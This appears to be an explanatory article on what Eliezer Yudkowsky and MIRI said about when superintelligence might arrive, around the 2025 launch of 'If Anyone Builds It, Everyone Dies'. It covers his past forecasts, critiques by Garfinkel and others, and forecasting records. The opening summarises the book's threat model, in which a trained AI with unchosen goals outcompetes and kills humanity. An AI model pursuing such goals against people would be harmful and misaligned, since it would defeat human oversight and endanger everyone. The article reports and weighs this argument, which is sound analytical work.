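# What Eliezer Yudkowsky said about when superintelligence would arrive during the 2025 launch of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

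## What had Yudkowsky said about dates before the book?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about artificial intelligence that is smarter than people. Little, Brown and Company published it on 16 September 2025, and it had reached the New York Times best-seller lists by early October. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher and writer who dropped out of school in eighth grade and has written about superhuman AI since the 1990s. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which Soares leads.

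The book is about superintelligence (ASI), which is AI that substantially surpasses humans at every kind of mental work. This is a more demanding standard than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. In his early writing, Yudkowsky also used an older term, "the Singularity", for the moment when smarter-than-human minds arrive.

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument starts with how companies make AI today. Engineers train a model by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour as code, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the finished system has. Training favours systems that pursue goals, because they do better on many tasks. But it gives engineers no reliable way to choose the goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it "vanishingly unlikely" that those goals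 would match human values. A superintelligence would compete with people for the resources they live on, and people would lose, as they lose at chess to the program Stockfish. Nobody can say in advance how it would win, just as nobody who plays worse than Stockfish can list its winning moves in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a worldwide halt to large-scale development of general AI.

This argument concludes that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone dies. It doesn't cover when that might happen, so a reader could accept every step and expect superintelligence in 2030 or in 2130. People in the field call an estimate of when someone will build AGI or superintelligence a timeline, and they give it as a date, a range or a set of probabilities. Forecasters often reduce a timeline to its median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. The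 median doesn't show how widely the probabilities are spread, and someone with a median of 2050 may still see one chance in ten of arrival within the decade.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had been giving timelines, or declining to give them, for about 25 years. At first he named years freely, a habit that Kevin Roose of the New York Times recalled during the launch.

### Named years, 1999 to 2001

Yudkowsky's earliest dates were for nanotechnology, the engineering of machines atom by atom. In an essay he last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, he guessed that it would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought it was powerful enough to destroy the planet and that someone would almost certainly misuse it deliberately. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected this and other early forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). As he understands it, the fear of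 nanotechnology was a substantial part of the case for founding what became MIRI, which planned to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology weapons arrived. Also in 1999, Yudkowsky gave 2020 as "the most realistic estimate" for a self-improving AI to take off, and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015.

The forecast that critics quote most often dates from 2001, when MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and planned to build the AI itself. It expected its "final-stage AI" to pass the human level "sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The next sentence of the original, which Garfinkel does not quote, calls this "only a guess, and heavily contingent on funding levels". Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been about 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it at both ends until a date outside the range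 no longer seemed very likely. The published range is therefore a rough confidence interval, though he attached no percentage to it.

In a 2001 essay, Yudkowsky denied that he "projected" a date for the Singularity. He had a "target date" of 2005, which he thought he would have a reasonable chance of meeting if someone gave him $100 million a year. He had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. When the writer Kevin Kelly later listed people's Singularity predictions, he gave Yudkowsky's as 2005, but that was never Yudkowsky's best guess. It was his target and the low end of the range.

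Nanotechnology of the kind he feared did not arrive by 2010, there was no nanotech war by 2015, and no AI had passed the human level by 2020, so these forecasts failed. The proviso about funding softens the 2001 forecast only a little, since companies with vastly more money than the institute had not built such an AI by 2020 either. The 2005 target was a hope that depended on funding, which nobody provided.

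On his website, Yudkowsky now asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'".

### Refusals and hints, 2017 to 2024

Dated statements are scarcer after that. In 2017 MIRI reported that its researchers had no consensus on timelines. It said that, averaging their views, there was a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not exist by, for example, 2035, but that staff had moved towards earlier dates over the previous year or two. Yudkowsky's own estimate within that average is unknown.

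Yudkowsky explained his policy of not naming years in December 2021, in a long imaginary dialogue he wrote against a report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Cotra had used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and had arrived at a median date of about 2050. Yudkowsky thought the method worthless for timing. When pressed for his own view, he answered, "I consider naming particular years to be a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He said he had held back from turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the stated numbers would be stupider than the intuitions. He also worried that such numbers could harm people's mental health, including his own.

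He then conceded that his outward behaviour seemed to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". People still argue over whether that counts as a prediction. It is at most a reluctant, loose guess, since medians of 2028 and 2040 would both fit it. Elsewhere in the dialogue he went slightly further, saying that if the training methods of the day turned out to be the ones that ended the world, the end would probably come before "say 2040(???)" (question marks in the original).

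Over the next two years, he hinted at dates mostly by writing about how long children might live. On 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he tweeted that merely scaling it up would probably not produce AGI and that the rest might take "surprisingly long". He then indicated what he meant by long, writing that parents conceiving now "may have a fair chance of their child living to see kindergarten". In a March 2023 article for Time calling for a halt to large training runs, he wrote of the grief of watching a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would not get a chance to grow up.

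One reader later combined these remarks with Yudkowsky's bets on the prediction market Manifold that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030 (at prices up to 40 percent) and inferred a median of 2029. This estimate is shaky because nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so the price someone accepts is poor evidence of what they believe. A fair chance of reaching kindergarten, around 2028, is also compatible with many medians.

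Yudkowsky came closest to giving a number in February 2024, when Tom Lamont interviewed him for a Guardian article on modern Luddites. HOLO's *AI Researcher Anticipates Apocalypse in Five Years* (2024) reprinted his answer. He began reluctantly, "If you put me to a wall and forced me", then said that the "current remaining timeline" looks "more like five years than 50 years". He added, "Could be two years, could be 10."

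Counting from the interview, that puts the middle at early 2029 and the range at early 2026 to early 2034. He gave the estimate reluctantly, as a guess, and attached no probability to any part of the range. He did not quite say what would happen when the time ran out, but he presumably meant the end of the world rather than a laboratory milestone, since in the same article he gave humanity only "a shred of a chance" of surviving. Early 2026 has passed, but he had said only that it "could be two years", and the rest of the range is still open. HOLO's title leaves out the range and the caveats and keeps only the five years. Kelly's list had done much the same with 2005, and that experience might have made him less willing to volunteer numbers.

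### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

In the spring of 2022, Yudkowsky announced that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and could at best "die with dignity". His p(doom), the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, was close to 100 percent. Garfinkel wrote his essay after this announcement and saw readers taking that number on trust. He argued that they should trust Yudkowsky no more than anyone else who was smart and had thought about AI risk for a long time because, he said, Yudkowsky had a record of making dramatic predictions with too much confidence.

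Of his six examples, only the nanotechnology forecast and the 2001 range are about dates, and they are the two he considered fairly clear-cut. Another comes from a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky pictured AGI arriving when a small team goes down into a basement with a few deep insights and comes back with a program clever enough to rewrite itself. Under questioning, he allowed that economic output might then plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson had put more weight on computing power and data, and Garfinkel thought the following decade fit Hanson's view better. The disagreement also bears on timing, because if a few insights are enough, growth in the world's computing power can't be used to predict when they will come.

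In two further examples, Garfinkel argued that Yudkowsky had treated arguments for AI risk as stronger than they were. The last example was that Yudkowsky had never publicly reckoned with the other five. Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked, expected a full survey to reflect better on Yudkowsky, and thought there was about an even chance that he would have to correct something.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, thought the exercise was unfair. He compared holding the 1999 essay against Yudkowsky to digging up somebody's high-school essays. Yudkowsky had called the 2001 forecast a guess, and Habryka read it as more like a 70 percent interval than a 90 percent one. The later examples were unresolved disagreements in which Habryka thought Yudkowsky was mostly right, so he didn't fault Yudkowsky for not retracting views he still held.

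Habryka's defence of the early dates is only half convincing. Yudkowsky's youth and his disclaimer are good reasons not to hold his early opinions against him, but the forecasts still failed. Garfinkel asked what Yudkowsky had learned from the failures, and later added that most twenty-year-olds with odd opinions do not found an organisation and spend years working on them.

Defenders could point to an answer of sorts in the 2021 dialogue, where Yudkowsky brings up "a certain teenaged futurist" and his 1999 dates. He credits the young man with having been plainly wrong in a way he could notice, while others hide behind dignified, very wide probability distributions. The point is fair but awkward for Yudkowsky. A forecast of 2005 to 2020 can be proved wrong in 2021, but in the same dialogue he set out a policy of declining to name years, which protects a forecaster from being proved wrong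 better than any wide distribution could.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised a different objection. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that people who break new ground make big claims and get some of them wrong, while those with clean records mostly never said anything bold enough to fail. He would discount Yudkowsky's confidence but still take the general direction of his views very seriously. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but denied that this made his probabilities unusually reliable. He also conceded that he had not done enough to show how to weigh the two against each other, and that he might have to drop one of the six examples.

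Garfinkel has the stronger argument about dates. Originality can explain why Yudkowsky worried about superhuman AI early, and it may be a reason to read him on what such a system would do, but it doesn't make him better at predicting the year it will arrive. Still, the evidence that he predicts years badly is thin. It consists of a handful of guesses he made before he was twenty-three, and the dates he gave were all too early.

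One later forecast had a deadline. In 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected smoother progress, put odds on an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano said less than 8 percent and Yudkowsky more than 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the standard in July 2025, two months before the book came out, and Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a machine-written reference page, lists the bet as a win for him. The win is modest because the question was about a school mathematics contest and he had committed only to a figure above 16 percent, so the result favours him over Christiano by a factor of about two.

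## What did he say about dates during the launch, and how did interviewers respond?

Yudkowsky's most specific statement about timing in the years just before the launch was his range of two to ten years, from the February 2024 Guardian article. He is not known to have said anything as specific in the autumn of 2025. Most of his interviewers seem not to have pressed him for a date, and several talked as if time was short without asking how much he thought was left.

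### "Stop making up these numbers"

Kevin Roose's profile of Yudkowsky appeared in the New York Times on 12 September, four days before the book. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *DoomsdAI*. Roose had met Yudkowsky several times over the preceding months and thought the way Yudkowsky talked about doom had changed. Roose wrote that Yudkowsky had "once confidently predicted, with mathematical precision", how long superhuman AI would take to develop, but "now balks at those exercises".

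Yudkowsky asked him, "What is this obsession with timelines?" He said people used to trade timelines "the way that they traded astrological signs", and now traded probabilities of everybody dying in the same way. If the probability is quite large and you don't know when it will happen, he said, "deal with it. Stop making up these numbers."

Yudkowsky is refusing here to discuss dates, but he is also complaining about p(doom), and "these numbers" covers both. He hadn't always followed his own advice. Roose opens the profile by recalling that at their first meeting, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing Roose at 99.5 percent. He also didn't suggest that the danger was far off. Elsewhere in the profile he said that all he wanted out of life was for the world to turn back, so that "we get to not die in the immediate future". That sounds like a matter of years, though he didn't say how many.

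Roose's account of the change is a little off. The 2001 forecast was a loose guess, not a mathematically precise one, and Yudkowsky had adopted his policy of not naming years nearly four years before the book tour. Roose also left out the Guardian range, which was only nineteen months old and would have shown readers that Yudkowsky could still give a number when pressed.

In print, at least, Roose didn't argue the point. A few lines later he wrote that his own p(doom) "hovers somewhere between 5% and 10%", which made him "a tame moderate by comparison". He called it a rough, vibes-based measure, which is the kind of number Yudkowsky had asked people to stop making up. He attached no date to it, so readers learn that the two men disagree about how likely catastrophe is, but not whether they disagree about when superintelligence might arrive. The objections he raised with Yudkowsky were about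 research into the inner workings of AI models, the harms chatbots already do, and the benefits that a halt would delay.

Yudkowsky was also a guest that day on Hard Fork, the podcast Roose hosts with Casey Newton. The outline of Hard Fork's *Are We Past Peak iPhone? + Eliezer Yudkowsky on A.I. Doom* (2025) covers his basic argument, the Trump administration's push for faster AI, the events that might alarm the public, and whether violence against AI companies could ever help. It lists no segment on dates, although an outline could easily miss a passing remark.

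### A stage that lasted longer than expected

Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster whom Yudkowsky had helped persuade to worry about AI years earlier, interviewed both authors for publication day, 16 September. In Making Sense's *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), Harris assumed the danger was close, asking how MIRI's priorities had changed "as we cross the final yards into the end zone of some AI apocalypse".

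Yudkowsky and Soares answered by comparing the pace of AI progress with the pace of progress on alignment, the problem of building a very powerful AI that steers the world where its makers intended. MIRI had first tried to solve alignment, but Soares said it became clear that progress on it was not going to catch up with progress in AI itself. Yudkowsky said, "AI is going too fast. Alignment is going too slow." This claim about timing doesn't depend on a particular year. It could be true whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or in 2060, as long as solving alignment would take even longer. But the longer the wait, the harder it is to be sure that alignment won't catch up, so anyone as confident as Yudkowsky probably doesn't expect a long one.

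Harris then asked what had surprised them about AI over the past decade or so. The first to answer began with politics and how readily policymakers accepted the case for worry. On the technology, he said he "would not have guessed that we would hang around" with AIs that can talk and write some code but can't yet do AI research, and he hadn't expected this stage "to last quite this long". He said that exactly how AI goes has "never been an easy call", and that he could predict the endpoint but had never claimed to know the path.

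The machine-made list of quotations published with the transcript credits the "easy call" line to Yudkowsky, but it is probably Soares's. Although the transcript has no speaker labels, the line directly follows the account of meeting policymakers, with no sign of a change of speaker. The man who describes the next surprise imagines someone asking him, "So, Eliezer, what's the chance". Each author seems to have taken a turn, with the "easy call" line coming during Soares's.

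Whichever of them said it, the remark is an unusual admission that AI had progressed more slowly than he expected. He had thought AIs would be doing AI research by now, and Yudkowsky's early forecasts also had things happening too soon. The mistake is significant because MIRI thinks progress could run away once AI is good enough at AI research. The remark also seems to conflict with the claim on the book's website that experts "keep being surprised by how fast AI progress happens". Both can be true, because those experts are mostly forecasters who started with much later dates.

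The order in which AI abilities arrived surprised Yudkowsky. Until the last decade, he said, the field had expected computers to master mathematics and science before they could hold a conversation or write a school essay. The AIs of September 2025 could converse and write essays but were "not all that good at math and science just yet". He didn't say when he expected that to change.

In the free part of the Making Sense episode, Harris didn't ask Yudkowsky about dates. Harris brought up chatbots that couldn't count the letters in "strawberry", then said he was surprised that companies were releasing their systems to the public almost as soon as they became useful. He had imagined them keeping a powerful AI locked away while they decided whether it was safe. The episode page lists "the timeline for superintelligence" among the topics, so the three of them did discuss dates, but in the part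 reserved for subscribers.

### The companies' two to three years

Ezra Klein of the New York Times interviewed Yudkowsky on The Ezra Klein Show on 15 October. The episode notes describe AI companies "racing ahead" and a book that tries to warn the world "before it's too late". They include the question of what makes Yudkowsky so certain, but don't mention dates. The computer scientist Cal Newport went through the interview point by point on his own podcast. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he complained that Yudkowsky "never makes the case for how" anyone will succeed in building a superintelligence and goes straight to why it would be bad news. If Newport is right, the interview skipped the topic that would most naturally have led to a date, because it's hard to guess when something will happen without some idea of how.

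Soares also gave interviews. Introducing him on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Jon Bateman said that Soares wanted the international community to "quickly agree to a binding freeze" on most advanced AI research. On Clearer Thinking, on 16 October, Spencer Greenberg asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all if we built it. Soares said yes, if people built it "anytime soon" with anything like modern methods and understanding. He was describing the conditions under which building it would be deadly, not predicting that anyone would meet them soon.

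The longest discussion of dates known from the launch came on 25 October, when Chris Williamson interviewed Yudkowsky for more than an hour and a half. In the outline of Modern Wisdom's *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), a segment called "Predicting AI Timelines" starts 55 minutes in and lasts about nine minutes. According to the summary, nobody can predict the exact timing, but breakthroughs have sometimes come much sooner than experts expected, and the two to three years that AI companies cite "might be plausible". Scaling up current algorithms might be enough, or it might take one more breakthrough on the level of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies nearly all of today's AI. Such a breakthrough could end the world "in a snap".

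Two to three years from the interview would be late 2027 to late 2028. This is the closest the launch came to producing a number, but there are good reasons not to attribute it to Yudkowsky. The figure came from the companies. Software wrote the summary, and the wording leaves unclear whether he called the figure plausible or the software inferred that from his examples of early breakthroughs. Even if he did call it plausible, he may not have thought it likely. The figure also falls well within the range he gave the Guardian, so it isn't evidence that he had changed his mind.

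*foyle's shortform*, a post on LessWrong, contains quotations from the interview that an AI extracted from the transcript. "The future is hard to predict," Yudkowsky told Williamson. He then restated the book's thesis and called it "a pretty firm prediction". He also compared the public's enjoyment of chatbots to dancing through a field of daisies with "a huge cliff" at the end, but he didn't say how far away the cliff was.

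Williamson seems not to have challenged Yudkowsky's answer about dates. The conversation moved on to why the heads of AI companies might be in denial about the risks. It returned to prediction only near the end, when Yudkowsky said he had also failed to foresee the swing in public opinion after the release of ChatGPT.

Yudkowsky also posts often on X, but there is no traceable post of his about dates from August, September or October 2025.

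### What MIRI and the book's website published

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was more forthcoming in writing than he was in interviews. Its *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* is undated but quotes a remark from October 2024, so it was written after that. MIRI calls the timeline uncertain, but its best guess is "probably not long". Its staff "would not be surprised if ASI is developed in two or five years" but would be surprised if it were more than twenty years away. They admit they have no formal method for calculating a year.

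*The Problem*, a long summary of MIRI's position that Yudkowsky wrote with colleagues, makes a similar pair of statements near the top. It says they would be "uncomfortable ruling out" AI more capable than any human "in the next year or two", and "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. MIRI published the page in December 2024, and a version went up on a forum in August 2025 with a note that it had been written independently of the book. Because Yudkowsky put his name to it a month before the launch, it is the best evidence of what he was willing to say about dates at the time, though a whole group had to accept the wording.

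Both pages put the far end of the range at about twenty years. Their tone differs at the near end, because being unable to rule something out is a weaker claim than not being surprised by it. Neither page gives a probability. Someone who "would not be surprised" by an event might give it one chance in ten or one in two, so we can't derive a median from these sentences. The pages also describe slightly different events, since "more capable than any human" is a lower bar than superintelligence. MIRI expects the first to lead quickly to the second, so in its view the difference adds little time.

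The end date implied by "the next year or two" also moves later when the statement is republished. In August 2025, it was August 2027. MIRI kept the sentence when it last revised its own copy of the page in December 2025, which moved the end date to December 2027. A year in which nothing happens can't count against a statement of this kind as long as its authors keep republishing it.

*The Problem* also says MIRI's research scientists believe that if someone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. The sentence doesn't predict that anyone will develop it this decade, though it's easy to misread that way.

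In his most personal estimate from this period, Yudkowsky counted inventions instead of years. On the undated page, MIRI reports his best guess, "albeit it's only a guess", that developers need "zero to two more innovations as significant as transformers" to reach superintelligence. The transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. It lets a model weigh each word in a text against all the others when predicting the next word, and it trains efficiently on large numbers of chips. ChatGPT and its rivals are built on it. If no more innovations are needed, bigger and better-trained versions of existing systems would be enough. Otherwise, the date depends on when researchers come up with one or two more ideas as significant as the transformer, and MIRI says only that such ideas "don't land every year, but they land occasionally".

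The guess is therefore consistent with a date next year or one well into the 2030s. It also differs slightly from the Modern Wisdom summary. Both allow for the possibility that scaling alone will be enough, but deep learning was a much bigger advance than the transformer, which is one of many designs within deep learning. One more advance as big as deep learning could take longer to arrive than two as big as the transformer.

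On the same page, MIRI lists forecasts that people in the industry made in 2024. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted "AGI-like systems" by around 2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of "several thousand days". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic, said human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", but warned that it could take much longer. MIRI gives these forecasts little weight because companies can always hype their products, but it notes that the companies talk about five or ten years rather than twenty or fifty. Yudkowsky had drawn nearly the same contrast for the Guardian.

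In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into easy and hard calls. They write that they "do not pretend to be able to make hard calls", such as exactly when someone will produce the dangerous kind of AI. Some people will claim that it is imminent and others that it is incalculably far off, they write, but "nobody knows right now".

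Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to giving a range when they write, "Maybe it'll take another ten years. Or maybe a breakthrough will come tomorrow." The ten years could refer to superintelligence, but may refer only to the next big advance, since the sentence just before is about when "new qualitative AI improvements" will arrive. Superintelligence could need more than one such advance. In either case, they didn't offer ten years as a limit. The only specific years on the page are forecasts by users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who expected the first truly general AI in 2049 when asked in 2021, and in 2033 when asked in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no special knowledge, but nearly every example they chose is of a technology that arrived sooner than people expected, so a reader will probably come away thinking that superintelligence is near.

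### The statements side by side

In this table, "joint" means Yudkowsky and Soares together.

| Speaker or publisher | Date | Wording | Whose statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, on its page about timing | Undated, after October 2024 | "would not be surprised if ASI is developed in two or five years"; surprised if more than twenty | MIRI's |
| Yudkowsky, as reported on the same page | Undated, after October 2024 | "zero to two more innovations as significant as transformers" | Yudkowsky's own |
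| Yudkowsky and MIRI colleagues, in *The Problem* | December 2024; on a forum in August 2025 | "uncomfortable ruling out" the next year or two; "moderately surprised" by two decades | MIRI's, with Yudkowsky as co-author |
| The book's website | Undated, after July 2025 | "Maybe it'll take another ten years. Or maybe a breakthrough will come tomorrow." | Joint |
| Yudkowsky to Kevin Roose, reprinted in DT Next | 12 September 2025 | "What is this obsession with timelines?"; "Stop making up these numbers." | Yudkowsky's own |
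| Yudkowsky to Sam Harris on Making Sense | 16 September 2025 | "AI is going too fast. Alignment is going too slow." | Yudkowsky's own |
| One of the authors to Harris, in the same episode | 16 September 2025 | "never been an easy call"; had not expected the current stage "to last quite this long" | Probably Soares's |
| Soares to Spencer Greenberg on Clearer Thinking | 16 October 2025 | Deadly if built "anytime soon" with modern methods | Soares's |
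| Yudkowsky to Chris Williamson, quoted by foyle | 25 October 2025 | "The future is hard to predict." | Yudkowsky's own |
| Summary of the same interview, Modern Wisdom | 25 October 2025 | AI companies' two to three years "might be plausible" | Machine paraphrase of Yudkowsky |

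## Is it reasonable to refuse a date and still demand action now?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people can often foresee where a technology will end up, but not when it will get there. Even experts misjudge when breakthroughs will come, including their own. AI's abilities may also jump suddenly once a system passes some threshold, so the date could stay unclear until it is too late to act. Governments that wait for a date would therefore wait too long. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write, "We need to be able to act from a position of uncertainty ..."

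### Endpoints and dates

Their main example is Leo Szilard, the physicist who first predicted nuclear chain reactions. When he warned the United States about atomic weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready for testing in six years. The example supports them, since the government had good reason to act anyway. But Szilard's letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, did indicate that the matter was urgent. It said that scientists could almost certainly achieve a chain reaction "in the immediate future".

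The Wright brothers show how badly even insiders can misjudge timing. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, according to MIRI, or a thousand, according to the book's website. He and his brother flew in 1903. About two months before they did, the New York Times estimated that a working flying machine would take one to ten million years, based on how long evolution might need to give a bird wings.

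People remember both inventions partly because they arrived. MIRI's other examples are more mixed. Fusion power has been "twenty years away" for fifty years. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, came surprisingly early, while self-driving cars were delayed by rare failures that engineers struggled to fix. These cases support the claim that dates are hard to predict, but they give no reason to think superintelligence will come early rather than late.

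Not everyone agrees that the endpoint is easy to predict either. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review in Lawfare, lists the book's grounds for claiming that someone will eventually build superintelligence: companies are trying to, AI could speed up AI research, and nothing in physics forbids it. This is a decent case that it's possible and that people will keep trying. Kelsey Piper accepted much of it in her review for The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, but she guessed that current projects would produce systems superhuman in some respects and far from superintelligent in general.

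### Were the forecasters useless, or late?

Yudkowsky and Soares cite Metaculus forecasts for the arrival of the first general AI as evidence that experts misjudge AI. The forecast date was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Their series ends with the 2023 forecast. In early 2025 the median for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By late October, six weeks after the book came out, it had moved later, to June 2033, as shown beside a companion question by Anthony (2020). By mid-2026 Metaculus users had moved it earlier again, to November 2030, with a one-in-four chance of arrival before late March 2028 and the same chance of arrival after October 2036.

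The median was no earlier in the weeks after the launch than two years before, although the 2021 to 2023 figures seem to show it getting steadily closer. The figures also depend on which day one checks. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of October 2031, down from mid-2057 a year earlier, and neither figure matches the authors' series.

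The question is also about AGI rather than superintelligence, and its demanding tests include assembling a car from instructions. Metaculus users expected a weaker form of AGI in September 2027 and superintelligence about 28 months after that, which would be early 2030. That is several months before the median for the stronger form of AGI. Medians can't simply be added together, and different people answered each question, but the mismatch shows how rough these numbers are.

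If forecasts keep moving in the same direction, the forecasters were biased and anyone who noticed could have corrected for it, but if forecasts move back and forth, the forecasters may just be responding to news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* plotted the published medians of well-known forecasters and found both patterns. Most moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, and only one moved earlier. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The first shift looks like bias, and the movement since then looks more like responses to new evidence.

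The authors' other statistic is that AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, although superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, had given this only a 2.3 percent chance. The figure comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, whose forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute later scored in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Experts in the field gave the same outcome an 8.6 percent chance. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

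Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the experts did so by less, and Yudkowsky's figure for the Olympiad (more than 16 percent) was better than either group's. If nobody could judge timing, there would be little reason to expect people who knew more about AI to do better. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technological progress in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Extrapolating the current trend did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

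More recent results fit the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, by the end of 2026. By September it had scored 94 percent. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open math problem of Millennium Prize stature in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems.

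All this is a strong reason to doubt confident claims that superintelligence is decades away. It is a much weaker reason to follow Yudkowsky's advice to stop making up numbers, because a forecaster known to predict dates that are too late is still useful to anyone who adjusts for it.

MIRI's better reply is that forecasting a test score is different from forecasting superintelligence. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that describe how a model's performance on its training task improves with size, data and computing power. But nobody knows which point on those curves corresponds to superintelligence, and MIRI considers attempts to identify it almost purely speculative. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores therefore only partly carries over to forecasting superintelligence. The forecasters also disagree widely with one another. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*,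 a 2026 report on a large panel, found that the median expert expected AGI by 2050, about twenty years after the Metaculus date.

### Will a clearer warning come?

The argument depends mostly on the claim that waiting won't help. If the date were going to become clear several years ahead, governments could prepare a halt now and impose it later.

MIRI gives two reasons to doubt that it will. The first is that AI might suddenly become much more capable by crossing a threshold. Human and chimpanzee brains are broadly similar, but humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not, and the results of their thinking are radically different. AI might cross a similar one when it becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, with each improvement speeding up the next. The second is that it's hard to tell how far today's systems are from superintelligence. Critics used to point to specific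 things AI couldn't do, such as recognising images or playing Go, but AI now does them, and what it still lacks is mostly "intangibles".

Piper thought the book barely argued for this and rejected "wait and see" without proving that it should. She said more moderate people in AI safety want to study increasingly powerful systems and say they will support regulation if the danger is confirmed. Yudkowsky answers that you should ground a plane with a 50-50 chance of crashing before you run the tests. Piper agreed that waiting for proof would be too dangerous if a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight, but she called that possibility "the weakest part" of the book's argument. Still, she wasn't sure there would be a warning, and she thought nobody should be building superintelligence.

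Kraus also questioned why Yudkowsky and Soares expected a sudden jump from AIs weak enough to study safely to the first AI powerful enough to be a point of no return. He guessed that they were relying on a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, which he considered "far from certain". Without such a threshold, researchers might use each generation of AI to help make the next one safer. He also expected people to notice trouble along the way, such as job losses, scams with faked voices and video, or bioterrorism. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity isn't good at responding to shocks, a claim Kraus thought would need its own book to assess.

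Kraus and Piper are right that the book doesn't prove there will be a sudden jump. But MIRI's argument can hold without one. Even if progress is gradual, forecasters could remain unsure of the date until there is too little time left to negotiate a treaty.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called AI 2027, had an experience like this in 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The bigger surprise came in November, when the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI caused most of the speed-up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) put AI's contribution at a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier,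 even the AI Futures Project's most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by then.

They now expect AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. If they're right, people who study timing full-time got roughly a year's notice of that milestone, which is very little time for an international agreement. But the notice came from measurements of AI research, before anyone had built a superintelligence. So it supports the claim that warnings may come late more than the claim that no better warning will come.

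### How likely does early arrival have to be?

The case for acting now needs at least a minimum probability that superintelligence will come soon. Not knowing when it will come isn't enough on its own to justify a halt. Nobody knows when an asteroid will next devastate a continent either, but we think the chance in any given decade is tiny, so we don't reorganise the world economy around it.

The relevant probability is the chance that, if governments wait for a clearer warning before starting work on a halt, superintelligence arrives before the halt could take effect. Negotiating and enforcing a treaty would take years, so this probability is higher than the chance that superintelligence arrives this year. Multiplying it by the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and then by the number of people alive, gives the expected deaths from waiting.

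Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can support acting now without thinking it is likely to arrive soon. With about 8.3 billion people alive, a 1 percent chance that it arrives before anyone has acted comes to about 83 million expected deaths. For someone who thinks superintelligence has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, the same 1 percent comes to about 4 million. A far more skeptical commenter on *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%* put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than one in 10,000, which comes to fewer than 830,000 expected deaths even if AGI were certain to kill everyone.

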